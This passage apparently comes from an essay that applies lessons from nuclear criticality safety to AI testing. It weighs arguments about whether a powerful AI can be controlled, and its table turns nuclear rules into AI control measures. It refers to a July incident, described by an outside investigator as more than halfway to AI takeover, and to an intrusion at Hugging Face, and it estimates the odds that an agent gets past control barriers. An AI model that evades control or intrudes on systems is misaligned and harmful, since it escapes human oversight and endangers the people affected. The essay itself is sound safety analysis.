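Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, expects AI safety to develop as aviation safety did. He argues that no grand theory explains why aircraft crash. Engineers test them, build in redundancy, watch for anything unusual and fix each problem as it appears. Decker sees little use in pausing AI development to study alignment, because he doubts that researchers will find anything deep without working with the systems themselves. The work at Los Alamos partly supports his view, since theorists there knew the equations in 1943 but still needed experiments to find the critical mass.

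Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten with a parable in which slow-witted demons enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he behaves perfectly. They then plan to make a million copies of him, all stronger than they are, and take his good behaviour as evidence that they can control the copies. But he behaves well because they can punish him, and they won't be able to punish the copies. By contrast, whether a cracked engine part fails doesn't depend on whether engineers can still ground the aircraft.

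Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this reasoning furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people can correct a weak AI system after it fails, but that once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, the first serious failure leaves nobody to learn from it. A control method would then have to work the first time it was used on such a system, and success with weaker systems could not show that it would. An interview with Soares on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025) covers the related problem of how to predict the behaviour of systems that developers have "grown" rather than "crafted".

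The criticality record supports part of this argument. The 1951 crew had an excursion because their scram made a kind of change that their 1/M plot did not cover. Going from a model that people can overrule to one they can't would also be a change of kind. The July incident also showed how far misbehaviour can go before anyone stops it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside experts who investigated it, felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

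But the argument also assumes that some system will become powerful enough for one failure to be final, and that people won't learn enough from smaller failures beforehand. Alexander himself mentions early research suggesting that bad habits from one kind of training don't immediately spread to other settings. If that continues to hold, developers may have longer to find and correct them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more trust in institutions. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and call society's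 resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Their position implies that the size of an accident depends on both the model and the world around it. At Hugging Face, for example, the company's own staff stopped the intrusion. Stronger defences of this kind would reduce the harm from any failed test, even one at a laboratory with poor safeguards. They would also help against human attackers, so they would be useful even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong.

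Resilience works best when there is time to respond and something left to repair. It would help less against a fast attack on many targets at once, and nobody has measured how large an attack the world's hospitals or power grids could withstand.

So far the evidence fits Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan well, since people have recovered from every known failure of an AI test. It can't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they would also expect every failure to be recoverable until the first unrecoverable one. More evidence of this sort won't settle the dispute. Learning by trial is a reasonable policy when the worst plausible outcome of a test is a repeat of what happened in July. If a test could plausibly do permanent harm, its developer should have to do what the physicists attempted in 1942 and show beforehand, with a large margin, that it won't. People outside the company should be able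 to check the argument, as Compton never did.

### Which nuclear rules carry over

The rules from Pajarito and the Soviet laboratories about how people make decisions apply well to AI tests, but those that depend on neutron physics apply poorly.

| Nuclear rule | Does it carry over? | What it would mean for AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that an unmeasured system is critical | Yes | Assume that an untested model, or a tested one with new tools, can do the harm in question |
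| Write a plan, and stop if anyone doubts it is safe | Yes | Write down why it is safe to start, and again before restarting after an alarm |
| A loss of power leaves the machine safe | Yes | A failure of the control system stops the model |
| Publish accounts of accidents | Yes | Include accidents that did little harm |
| Operate from a distance | With changes | Cut physical connections, and control what people carry out |
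| An automatic scram | With changes | Stop the run when a monitor detects a breach, even if nobody understands it yet |
| At least two independent failures before an accident | With changes | Use barriers that share no software, passwords or staff |
| No step may cut 1/M by more than half | With changes | Limit how much a model can improve between tests, with a wide margin for error |
| Extend the 1/M plot to zero | No | No known score marks the point of danger |
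| Rely on the inverse-square law | No | Adding more software between a model and the internet does not weaken an attack by a known amount |

The rule about independent failures needs the most care. A one in 10,000 chance of getting past two unrelated barriers would be reassuring for a few attempts, but OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of its models. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent, and it would be higher if the agents shared what they learned. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its controls must be independent across prevention, detection and mitigation. That is the right aim, but the barriers must also withstand a deliberate search for weaknesses.

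Pajarito's rules applied from the moment a crew began building an assembly, but outside testers of AI often see a model only shortly before release, and some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a smart model with bad aims "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Safeguards should therefore be in place before the first test, and outside testers should have access during training.

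The rule about publishing accidents may be the easiest to adopt. Los Alamos circulated accounts of its excursions so that others would not repeat the errors, and American and Russian specialists later combined their records. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report safety incidents. According to Booth, however, they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what happened in July. All 60 criticality accidents killed fewer than 25 people. If the nuclear industry had waited for an accident that killed 50 before sharing its records, it would have learned very little from them.
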